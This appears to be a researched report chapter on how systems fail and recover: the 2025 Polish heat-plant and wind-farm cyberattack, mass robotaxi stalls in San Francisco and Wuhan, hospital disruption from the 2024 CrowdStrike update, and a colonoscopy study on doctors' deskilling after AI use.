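The official claim that there were no other negative consequences was wrong. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described an attack on a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. The prime minister had already mentioned two heat and power plants in January, but CERT Polska's first report covered only the large one because analyzing the other took more than three months.

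The attackers were active in the smaller plant's network from about 5.30 that morning. At around 7.00 the plant lost its steam turbine and its process-water treatment system, which interrupted the joint production of heat and electricity. The attackers had put the controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password, so staff could not simply restart them. They had also made seven converter boxes and three network switches unreachable.

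Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake. They did not spend long looking for the cause. At about 7.30 they began resetting the controllers to factory settings and loading their own backup copies of the control programs, and the outage was short. CERT Polska credits their quick response with preventing any interruption of customers' heat or electricity, but does not explain what supplied the heat in the meantime. Many such plants can send steam past an idle turbine to the heating network, and the water in the pipes stays hot for some time, so the plant probably had some time to restore its controllers before customers lost heat, much as the hilltop reservoir gave the waterworks time.

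The backup copies were a simple form of supply-chain contingency. The plant did not have to wait for a manufacturer because it had the programs on site and its staff knew how to load them. A backup protects an AI controller in the same way if it includes everything the model needs to run, such as its settings and supporting software, and if the supplier's licence lets the operator run the old version without asking permission.

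The quick repair had drawbacks. The attackers remained in the network until about 10.10, some two and a half hours after repairs began, and could have tried to stop the controllers again. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, which Siemens, the manufacturer, confirmed could not be recovered. Staff had mistaken the attack for a technical fault, as had staff at the Saudi petrochemical plant, who restarted it with the intruders still inside. The mistake did less harm in Poland because the plant reported the event for information, and CERT Polska, which knew of the other attacks that day, investigated it as a possible attack. Even so, little evidence remained, and according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router had older software that kept its log through a reset.

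Loading the backups at once was a reasonable choice because 50,000 people depended on the plant during a cold spell. A plant that continuously copies its logs to a separate machine can do a reset without destroying records that investigators need.

The attackers had reached this heat plant from one of the wind farms through a private mobile network that both sites used. A grid operator managed the network, which allowed any device on it to contact any other. The two sites had no other connection. This is a documented case of the spread between facilities for which Thapa and colleagues found so little evidence, although it passed through ordinary communications equipment and not through a shared model. It also complicates the case for better links to small power stations, since the attackers got into the heat plant through the same network that let an operator control a wind farm remotely.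 CERT Polska advises companies to block devices on such networks from contacting one another unless they need to, and to treat a network they cannot inspect as no more trustworthy than the internet.

### Replacing the ruined equipment

Restarting the damaged devices at the farms was not enough. Phil Tonkin of Dragos told SecurityWeek that engineers had developed a way to repair RTUs, but that some were so badly damaged that "there was no way to restore them in the field". Those had to be taken to a workshop or replaced. Other devices still worked but had lost their settings. Kozak (2026), a director at Poland's energy regulator, notes in the presentation *System Resilience* that the factory resets made the installations harder to restore. She also summarizes the government's January advice to owners, which includes keeping backups of configurations. Without a backup, a technician with a working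 device must still find out how the previous one was set up.

Recovery also required clean software. Some of the RTUs could check whether new software came from the manufacturer, but nobody had switched the check on, and until a later version an attacker could bypass it anyway. Reinstalling the old version with the old settings would have restored the weakness along with the service. SecurityWeek reported that Hitachi Energy, whose RTUs and relays were among the ruined devices, urged customers to update their devices. A replacement device also needs a new password before anyone connects it.

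The published accounts do not cover how long any of this took, how many devices the owners replaced, whether they had spares or what it cost. The government's reply to a member of parliament, who had asked whether detailed emergency plans existed for a partly successful attack, does not cover these points either. In that reply, Olszewski (2026) listed operators' legal duties to provide for continuity and laws still in preparation, and added that Poland had not asked the European Union or NATO for help. CISA advised in its alert that owners who cannot yet install software that verifies updates should allow in their emergency plans for devices that no longer work at all.

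An ordinary stock of spares is too small when every site fails at once. If a hypothetical company has 30 farms and each RTU breaks down once in 20 years on average, it can expect one or two breakdowns a year, and three spares seem ample. If all 30 fail on one day, it is 27 short. Even if it finds the missing units, two repair crews that can each finish one site a day need 15 working days, and other owners may be calling the same manufacturer and crews.

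AI software has an advantage here, because a company can copy a stored model to thirty sites in an evening if the computers there are intact. For hardware, a company can keep more spares, share a stock with its neighbours, or buy from two manufacturers so that one weakness is less likely to disable all its equipment. Using two manufacturers costs more in training and maintenance, and in Poland it would not have been enough on its own, since the attackers destroyed RTUs from both Hitachi and Mikronika.

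### When nobody can stop a farm

The farms would keep running on local control during such a repair, which would take about three weeks. This works as long as the grid can take their power, but an operator sometimes needs a farm to produce less. Suppose two farms send 100 megawatts to a town over two lines, each of which can carry 80, and a storm brings down one line. Normally the control room would order the farms to cut their combined output to 80 megawatts, and the town would lose only 20. Without the link, the control room can't send that order, so the remaining line overloads until a protection relay disconnects it and the town loses all 100. Someone can drive to the farms and turn them down by hand, but in snow the drive may take longer than the line can tolerate the overload.

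Local protections reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. European rules require newer generators to reduce their output automatically when the grid's frequency rises too far, which happens when the system as a whole has too much power. An overloaded line near one farm barely affects the frequency, so the rule does not help the town. A relay responds to local faults, but like the safety instrumented system of a chemical plant, it can only disconnect equipment.

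Engineers could instead program a farm to halve its output after 15 minutes without contact. If 30 farms of 20 megawatts each did this at the same time, the grid would suddenly lose 300 megawatts, and an attacker could cause the loss just by cutting the links. Setting a different delay at each farm would give other power stations time to make up the difference. Continuing to run unchanged seems the better default for a farm on a strong part of the grid, with a gradual reduction reserved for farms whose lines are easily overloaded. In either case, the owner has to choose the setting in advance, because nobody can send it once the link is down.

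### An AI dispatcher that approves each action

The Polish farms kept running because the control room set limits and left the local controllers to act within them. If a central AI dispatcher had to approve each action, whether to get more power from the wind or to catch mistakes, a turbine that lost contact with it could not adjust its blades to a rising wind. The turbine's designers would therefore have to make it stop when no answer came, and the attack on 29 December would have shut down generation at every farm it cut off.

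Such a design solves the problem of a farm that nobody can stop, because withholding approval is enough to stop it. But a faulty update to the dispatcher, an attacker who captures it, or a supplier that withdraws the model can then stop every farm at once, even with all the links intact.

Giving the farms longer-lasting permission avoids most of this. Each morning the dispatcher could send every farm a schedule of upper limits for the next 24 hours, which the farm would store and act freely within. After a day without contact, the farm would switch to a fixed, more cautious limit set by people. The local controller should be able to stop a turbine at any time without asking, and the control room needs a way to command the farms without going through the AI, in line with the advice of CISA and its partners.

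The dispatcher would also need a sensible way to handle missing readings. If thirty farms kept producing 600 megawatts but their readings stopped arriving, a program that treated missing readings as zero would register 600 megawatts of lost generation. It would then order other power stations to make up a shortage that did not exist, the same error that started the pumps at the imaginary waterworks. A dispatcher that treated the output as unknown could estimate it from the weather forecast and from meters at the grid operator's end of the lines.

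Continuing to run without remote control is a good default for a wind farm because the previous day's instructions are usually still safe. Designers of driverless cars cannot assume that earlier instructions are still safe on a street, so a car that needs remote help and cannot get it generally stops where it is.

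## Robotaxis that stopped in traffic in San Francisco and Wuhan

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and blocked fire crews, buses and an ambulance. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, some on elevated expressways. Unlike the attacks in Saudi Arabia and Poland, both events involved AI directly, because AI drives these cars. Most of the harm came from cars standing still, which their designers intended them to do when in doubt.

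### What a driverless car does when it is uncertain

When the traffic lights at a junction are out, a robotaxi can continue by treating the junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. It can also send a request to a remote worker and wait for the reply, pull over to the kerb, or stop in its lane.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that a remote worker sends a Waymo car a signal about the safest action, and the car's own software, not the worker, then drives. One worker can therefore serve many cars, as long as they do not all need help at once.

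The industry calls a robotaxi's safe state a "minimal risk condition". Smith, a law professor, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the standard defining the levels of automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as one. Without one, a company can meet the definition by leaving its car in the middle of the road. A level 4 car should reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

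Other drivers can usually get around a single stopped car. Suppose an ambulance's route passes 20 of a district's 400 junctions. One car stopped at a random junction has a 5% chance of being on that route, and if it is, the ambulance can take the next street. With 100 cars stopped at random junctions, the ambulance would meet five on average, and the next street would probably have some too. A fleet is therefore in a safe state only when its cars are out of the traffic lanes, even though standing still may be safe for each car on its own.

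### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless passenger services, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Some traffic lights were dark from noon, but Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm the company began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power.

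Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for a reply. At about 5 pm, these requests rose well above the usual number and replies slowed. At 5.55 pm the company suspended its service and sped up parking cars or returning them to depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

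Waymo said in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it began deploying its cars. The checks worked for a small fleet, but a larger one produced more requests than staff could answer promptly. Waymo said it was now adapting the checks to its current scale.

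Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, about two per car, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted stops as cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo declined to give the number of stops at a January hearing, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but released it three weeks later.

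Some experts had suspected that the blackout cut the mobile network, disconnecting the cars from the remote workers. Waymo's explanation of a backlog fits the high share of cars that eventually drove on, although patchy coverage could have made the delays worse. Waymo has not published how long the cars waited, which would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### What the city recorded

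*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also give the views of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describe how Waymos obstructed emergency crews. A stationary Waymo stopped an ambulance dispatched at 5.14 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for more crews. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire.

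City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a city hearing in March that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. This was a common-cause failure, because the same surge held up both the cars and the people trying to get them moved. Mayor Daniel Lurie ended up texting the locations of stuck cars to Waymo's chief executive himself, in five messages over three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

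The city found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo suspended its service. Suspending a taxi service stops new rides, but the cars still have to get off the road. In seven of the reports, Waymos blocked the city's public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Passengers who can't get a robotaxi can normally take a bus, so the stopped cars were also obstructing the fallback service.

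The city admits that it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout using its records. Emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and most were unrelated to robotaxis. The city also thinks its count is too low, because staff put their work ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city recorded at least four such incidents.

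A California regulator was looking into the stalled cars within days, according to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The Public Utilities Commission then considered the incident while drafting new rules, but does not seem to have published a finding. Waymo told the commission that the incident raised no safety issue for those rules to address. San Francisco asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and for joint exercises to test them.

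The city has the better argument. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cause looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. If he is right, testing the cars one at a time would not have found the problem. He told Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that operators could handle an earthquake.

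### A queue of 400 cars

At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, so the following example uses invented numbers to show how such a backlog forms. Suppose 400 cars send a request at the same moment, and 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer one. Together the workers clear 40 requests a minute, so the last car waits 10 minutes and the average wait is about five.

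The queue then persists because a car that gets its answer soon reaches another dark junction. If each car drives for five minutes between requests, the fleet settles at about 200 cars driving and 200 stopped in the road.

Doubling the staff to 40 cuts the longest wait in the first wave to five minutes and removes most of the lasting queue. Answering the whole first wave within a minute would take 200 workers, nearly all of whom would be idle on a normal day. An operator could train other employees to help in an emergency, but they would have to start helping within minutes.

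Reducing the number of requests is cheaper than adding workers. If only one dark junction in four leads to a request, the first wave falls to 100 and the last car waits two and a half minutes. After that, the original 20 workers can keep up easily. Waymo's software change reduces requests by letting staff mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars why the signals are dark. The company has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner.

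The operator can also let the car take some actions without a remote worker's approval. Suppose a car that has waited 60 seconds may cross at walking pace if its sensors show a clear junction, and must otherwise pull over at the nearest safe place. The workers answer 40 cars in the first minute, and the other 360 then act without them. This resembles the day-long permission for wind farms, but it lasts a much shorter time and covers a narrower set of actions. It also works when the link to the remote workers is down, which extra staff would not fix.

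The order in which cars get answers also matters. Smith noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If ten stand in a line and the front one is 390th in the queue, the nine behind it cannot use their answers. Answering the front car first frees all ten, but the software can prioritize that car for this reason only if it treats the cars as a group. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a kind of triage for urgent problems.

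### The stoppage in Wuhan

Wuhan's traffic police began receiving reports of stopped Apollo Go cars at about 8.57 pm (Zhang, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, 2026). Some were stuck in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays*, 2026). At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic officer quoted by Reuters (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into the traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

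*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) says that the police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the robotaxis from behind. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that his car stopped on an elevated ring road and that customer service did not answer. After half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

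The police's preliminary finding was a "system failure", which could mean a broken network, a crashed server or a bad software update. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a communication failure between the cars and the company's computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, stated as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform and stopped as their safety rules required, but it named no source. A loss of contact is plausible because so many cars stopped together and Lu's could still move. The cause remains unconfirmed, however, and a faulty update sent to many cars at once might have looked much the same to passengers.

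An official at Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that the authorities would publish their conclusions. On 5 September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. No final finding seems to have appeared since.

### China's response

Chinese authorities suspended new permits for driverless vehicles in April, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis, start pilot projects or enter new cities, but Baidu's rivals kept their existing services running. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Some cities began issuing permits again after an industry-wide review ended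 in late June, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

Baidu's service in Wuhan took about four months to return, while Waymo's in San Francisco took a day. Residents saw Apollo Go cars back on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers inside, and by August passengers could book rides in some outer districts. The return was cautious, but without a published cause, nobody outside the company and the authorities can judge whether it was cautious enough.

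On 30 July, China issued its first mandatory national safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that such a system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. The standard also specifies when and how a car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. According to 凤凰网, the draft submitted for approval in June required a car to rely on its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. If a lost connection stopped the cars in Wuhan, that requirement addresses the cause, but it takes effect 15 months after the event.

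The government has also proposed a new road traffic law. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the stoppage led to the proposal. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, lists nine articles on automated vehicles in the draft, which the legislature published for comment on 28 August.

The guide also describes rules that have applied to driverless test and demonstration vehicles in Shanghai since 30 October. Operators must send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes, and must have one remote safety officer per car, or per three cars if the authorities approve. At the lower ratio, the invented fleet of 400 would have 134 officers, who could clear the first wave of requests in about a minute and a half. The 15-minute rule is harder to meet when many cars stop together, unless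 most of them can first move out of the way on their own.

### A blackout outside and a fault inside

In San Francisco, the trigger came from outside the company and was visible to everyone, since human drivers faced the same dark traffic signals. Waymo had several hours of warning before requests to its staff surged. It could have suspended service in mid-afternoon, while staff were still answering promptly.

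In Wuhan, the roads and signals were apparently working normally, and the evidence points to a fault in Baidu's own system. Drivers had no reason to expect a stationary taxi in the fast lane of an expressway, so stopping there was more dangerous than stopping at a congested junction. If the link between Baidu and the cars had failed, the company could not have used it to tell them to pull over. The cars would have needed instructions for losing the link already stored on board, as the Polish wind turbines that kept generating without their control room did.

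Because the triggers differ, a remedy for one city may do little in the other. Marking a region as blacked out would not have helped in Wuhan, and a rule for pulling over after a lost connection would not have applied to a Waymo car that was still connected and waiting in a queue for an answer. An operator could cover both cases by having the car act based on how long it has gone without an answer, whatever the reason.

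### Blocked roads or collisions

Cars that proceed without confirmation may block fewer roads but hit more people. *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* (Gioino, 2026) lists robotaxis that moved when they should have stayed put. In Atlanta in February 2026, a Waymo drove through an active police scene. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Even pulling over can therefore be the wrong choice.

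Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals, which suggests that they can usually manage such junctions, but the company has not said how many crossings needed confirmation or how often a worker told a car to wait. The refusal rate matters more. With 2,000 requests for confirmation, for example, dropping the check would let through two bad crossings if workers refused one request in 1,000, but 100 if they refused one in 20. A regulator could ask for this rate before approving any change to the rule.

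Waiting can also be dangerous, as the delayed ambulance and the rear-end collisions in Wuhan show. At a dark junction, a car with working sensors that stops fully and then crosses at walking pace is unlikely to hurt anyone badly. That seems better than standing there for ten minutes on a night when ambulances need the road. On an expressway, a car that has lost only its connection should leave the fast lane and stop on the shoulder. A car whose sensors or brakes have failed, or which may have hit someone, should stay where it is until a person has checked it. Whether a car may move should therefore depend on what has failed, and its designers must make sure it can tell a lost connection from a damaged sensor.

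Withdrawing the fleet early mostly avoids this choice, because parked cars need neither confirmation nor permission to cross. But it leaves people without rides when other transport is limited, as the blackout had also forced San Francisco's rail services to cut back. It also requires space for several hundred cars, and Waymo's own facilities had lost power by mid-afternoon. An operator should therefore agree with the city in advance on places to park that do not depend on the depots, and store the list in the cars in case the network fails too.

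## Hospitals after the CrowdStrike outage and with AI tools switched off

Hospitals have to keep treating patients while their computers are down. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, including many in American hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days. The faulty file was ordinary automation, not AI. When a hospital loses an AI tool, its doctors may also have become worse at working without it. The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy.

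### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon product puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the sensor received two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor, which include its AI models, went out in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Small files describing new patterns of attack went out separately and more often, and customers had no such control over them. A hospital that kept its sensors a version behind could therefore still receive the faulty file.

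CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition of one type of pattern, which specified 21 values, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because both the earlier files and CrowdStrike's test files accepted anything as the 21st value. On 19 July a new file required the sensor to check that value. The sensor read past the end of its list, into memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

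A separate program checked each file before release, but it was also written for a sensor that supplied 21 values, so it passed the faulty file. CrowdStrike also trusted the file because four earlier ones of the same type had worked. None of those had used the 21st value, so their success didn't show that a file using it would work.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, just after midnight on the American east coast, and withdrew it at 05:27. It affected only Windows computers that were online in that period and had a sensor version from late February or later. Office computers that were off for the night were unaffected, but hospitals leave many of theirs on.

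Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far out of proportion to that share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the computers

Withdrawing the file was a shutdown at the source. It protected every computer that had not yet fetched the file, but did not repair those that had already crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine. It also loads early in startup to catch malicious software that does the same. An affected computer could therefore crash again before downloading the correction.

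*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone needed direct access to each affected computer to repair it. Typically, a technician started the computer in a limited mode and deleted the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, the technician also needed its recovery key. A hospital that stored those keys on a crashed server had to repair that server first.

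In a hypothetical hospital with 6,000 crashed computers, 30 technicians who each need 15 minutes per machine can repair 120 an hour. Repairing them all would take 50 hours, or five ten-hour days, provided that the technicians can find every machine.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online again by the afternoon of 24 July, nearly six days after the company withdrew the faulty update, and about 99% by 29 July. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery. But these percentages include sensors on computers that never crashed. If half of all the computers had crashed, for example, 97% online would mean that 6% of the crashed computers were still down.

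### Staged release, customer control and rollback

CrowdStrike now sends these files out in stages, first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups called rings. The company waits between rings to collect data on crashes and other problems, and withdraws a file if it finds any.

In a hypothetical staged release, an update goes to 8,500 computers, then 85,000, then 850,000 and then the rest, with an hour's wait after each of the first three groups. A file that crashes computers within minutes would reach only the first 8,500, but protection against a new attack would reach the last group three hours late.

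A hospital can reasonably delay a software update by three hours, but a delay of several weeks may not be reasonable. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) lists diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and delayed cancer care among the results. WannaCry spread through a weakness in Windows that Microsoft had fixed about two months earlier. A hospital that responded to the CrowdStrike outage by postponing every update would be more exposed to the next attack of that kind.

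Customers can now also choose where and when CrowdStrike's pattern files are installed. A hospital could install a file on its office computers in the morning and on those in intensive care in the evening. This requires staff who know what each computer does, and a small hospital may have nobody to spare, so the supplier's default order matters a great deal. Some customers also have to install each file early, because if they all chose the last group, any faults would first appear there.

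On 19 July, rolling back to the previous version worked only on computers that could still start and connect. Rolling back the others requires a copy of the previous version on the computer itself and something other than the faulty program to restore it. In November 2024 Microsoft announced Quick Machine Recovery, which lets a Windows computer that cannot start look for a repair over the network. Microsoft has also begun working with security companies on running their products outside the kernel, where a fault should stop only the product. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel component.

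By then the company had corrected the miscount, added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, and begun testing each field with a real value. It had also hired two outside firms to review the code, but they had only just started. The fixes for this fault are convincing, but the staged release matters more because it limits the damage from faults nobody has thought of.

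An AI model needs longer rollout stages than a security file. A crash is obvious within minutes, but no one will notice within an hour that a new version of a diagnostic model misses one more tumour in twenty. A hospital could run the new version in the background for several weeks, on the same images as the old one, and have specialists examine the cases where the two disagree.

### What internet scans showed about American hospitals

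No American organisation monitors whether hospitals' computer systems are working, so Tully and colleagues measured the outage from outside. They had already built a system to detect ransomware attacks on hospitals that use Epic, a widely used electronic health record system. It tested every three hours which of a hospital's internet addresses responded, and every two and a half hours it tested the interface that other programs use to request patient records.

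The team compared 19 July with the two weeks before and after. It counted a hospital as disrupted if the number of addresses that responded was at least two standard deviations from the recent average, or if the record interface stopped responding. By these tests, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) were disrupted.

Four researchers then visited the web addresses of 1,098 of the affected services and read the pages' code to work out what each one did. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including portals where staff view records, access to scans, fetal monitoring, and systems for sending documents when a patient moves between hospitals. Another 169 supported operations, such as staff rotas and networked printers. More than half were either irrelevant to care, like donation pages, or impossible to identify.

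About 58% of recoveries came within six hours, while 8% took more than 48. The paper describes these as percentages of services in one place and of hospitals in another, but they fit the 553 hospitals that the address scans had flagged. A hospital's internet services could recover this quickly even if repairs by hand took days, because they run on a limited number of servers, which technicians would sensibly fix first. The scans could not detect bedside computers, so a ward may still have been working on paper after the hospital's internet addresses were responding again.

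The record-interface failures are strongly linked to the outage. The scans recorded 128 that day, compared with an average of six a day in the preceding two weeks. The paper gives no similar comparison for the address scans, which flagged most of the 759 hospitals. If the counts followed a bell curve, about 2% of the 2,232 hospitals, or about 50, would fall that far below average in any one scan by chance. Some of the 759 were therefore probably unrelated to CrowdStrike, but too few to change the overall finding.

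The study covers mainly hospitals that use Epic, and its methods work poorly for cloud services and systems behind firewalls. No hospital staff confirmed what had failed, so a service could have been unreachable from the internet while doctors still used it inside the hospital, or the reverse. The study also did not measure harm to patients, so its count of 239 patient-facing services shows only opportunities for harm.

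### How a hospital works on paper

When the electronic record fails, a hospital switches to downtime procedures. A doctor who wants a blood test writes the order on a paper form, and a porter carries it to the laboratory with the sample. The laboratory telephones an urgent result to the ward or sends back a printed sheet. Nurses record medicines on a paper chart. Staff check the patient's history in a read-only copy of the record that a computer on the ward saved some hours earlier.

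Staff lose a safeguard at each step. The electronic system may warn that a patient is allergic to a drug, but with a paper form a doctor or pharmacist has to look it up. A local copy saved at six in the evening does not show a dose given at eight. When the system comes back, the record looks complete but has gaps until someone types in everything that happened while it was down.

The CrowdStrike outage is a good test of whether such procedures are independent of the system they replace. A ward computer that holds the local copy is no use if it runs Windows with the same security software and crashes as well. A hospital could keep some copies on machines with a different operating system, though it would then have to maintain a second type of machine. It should also store printed forms, since networked printers were among the services that failed.

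Hospitals can reduce their load too, by postponing operations that can wait and diverting ambulances. Large academic hospitals cancelled elective surgery during the outage. Diversion works only if a neighbouring hospital is running. If a third of hospitals fail independently, the chance that both of a hospital's two neighbours are down is about 11%, and it is higher if all three belong to one group that buys the same software. Diversion also shifts the strain to other hospitals. Dameff and colleagues linked a ransomware attack on one organisation to disruption in neighbouring emergency departments.

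There is little evidence on how safe hospital downtime is, so nobody can say with confidence how many extra injuries a day of working on paper causes. Tully and colleagues report that hospitals are often badly prepared for downtime, and that earlier studies associate it with more medical errors and less efficient work. They also report a lack of data on patient outcomes that would apply to hospitals in general.

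Hospital downtime can last for weeks. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike outage, cites an average of more than 24 days when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital onto downtime procedures. Hospitals evidently keep running for that long, but a procedure designed for a night of maintenance may depend on overtime and postponed surgery, neither of which can continue indefinitely.

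### Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

Paper forms can replace an electronic record, but the fallback for an AI tool that helps a doctor see something is the doctor's own eye. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to get bowel cancer less often afterwards.

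Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The tool then switched on and off automatically on different days, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

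The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged over 27 years of experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. At the old rate, they would have found them in about 184 of those 648 patients instead of 145. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

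A loss of skill is plausible. The researchers suggest that people who are used to an aid become less attentive without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI during colonoscopies, and another in which doctors detected fewer breast cancers when they expected computer support.

But other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been hurrying, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but the patients may also have differed in ways the records do not show. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may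 lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

The results with AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months before. Yet such tools raised detection by about eight percentage points in a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials that the study cites. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or something else, such as different patients or a heavier workload, had lowered detection with and without AI. The Budzyń team leans towards the first explanation and suggests that trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. The second seems at least as likely.

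It is also unclear how much the drop mattered for patients. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

### Norway and Japan found no lasting loss

The Polish study is still the main evidence for a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of it. Two other groups have looked for the effect in colonoscopy and did not find it.

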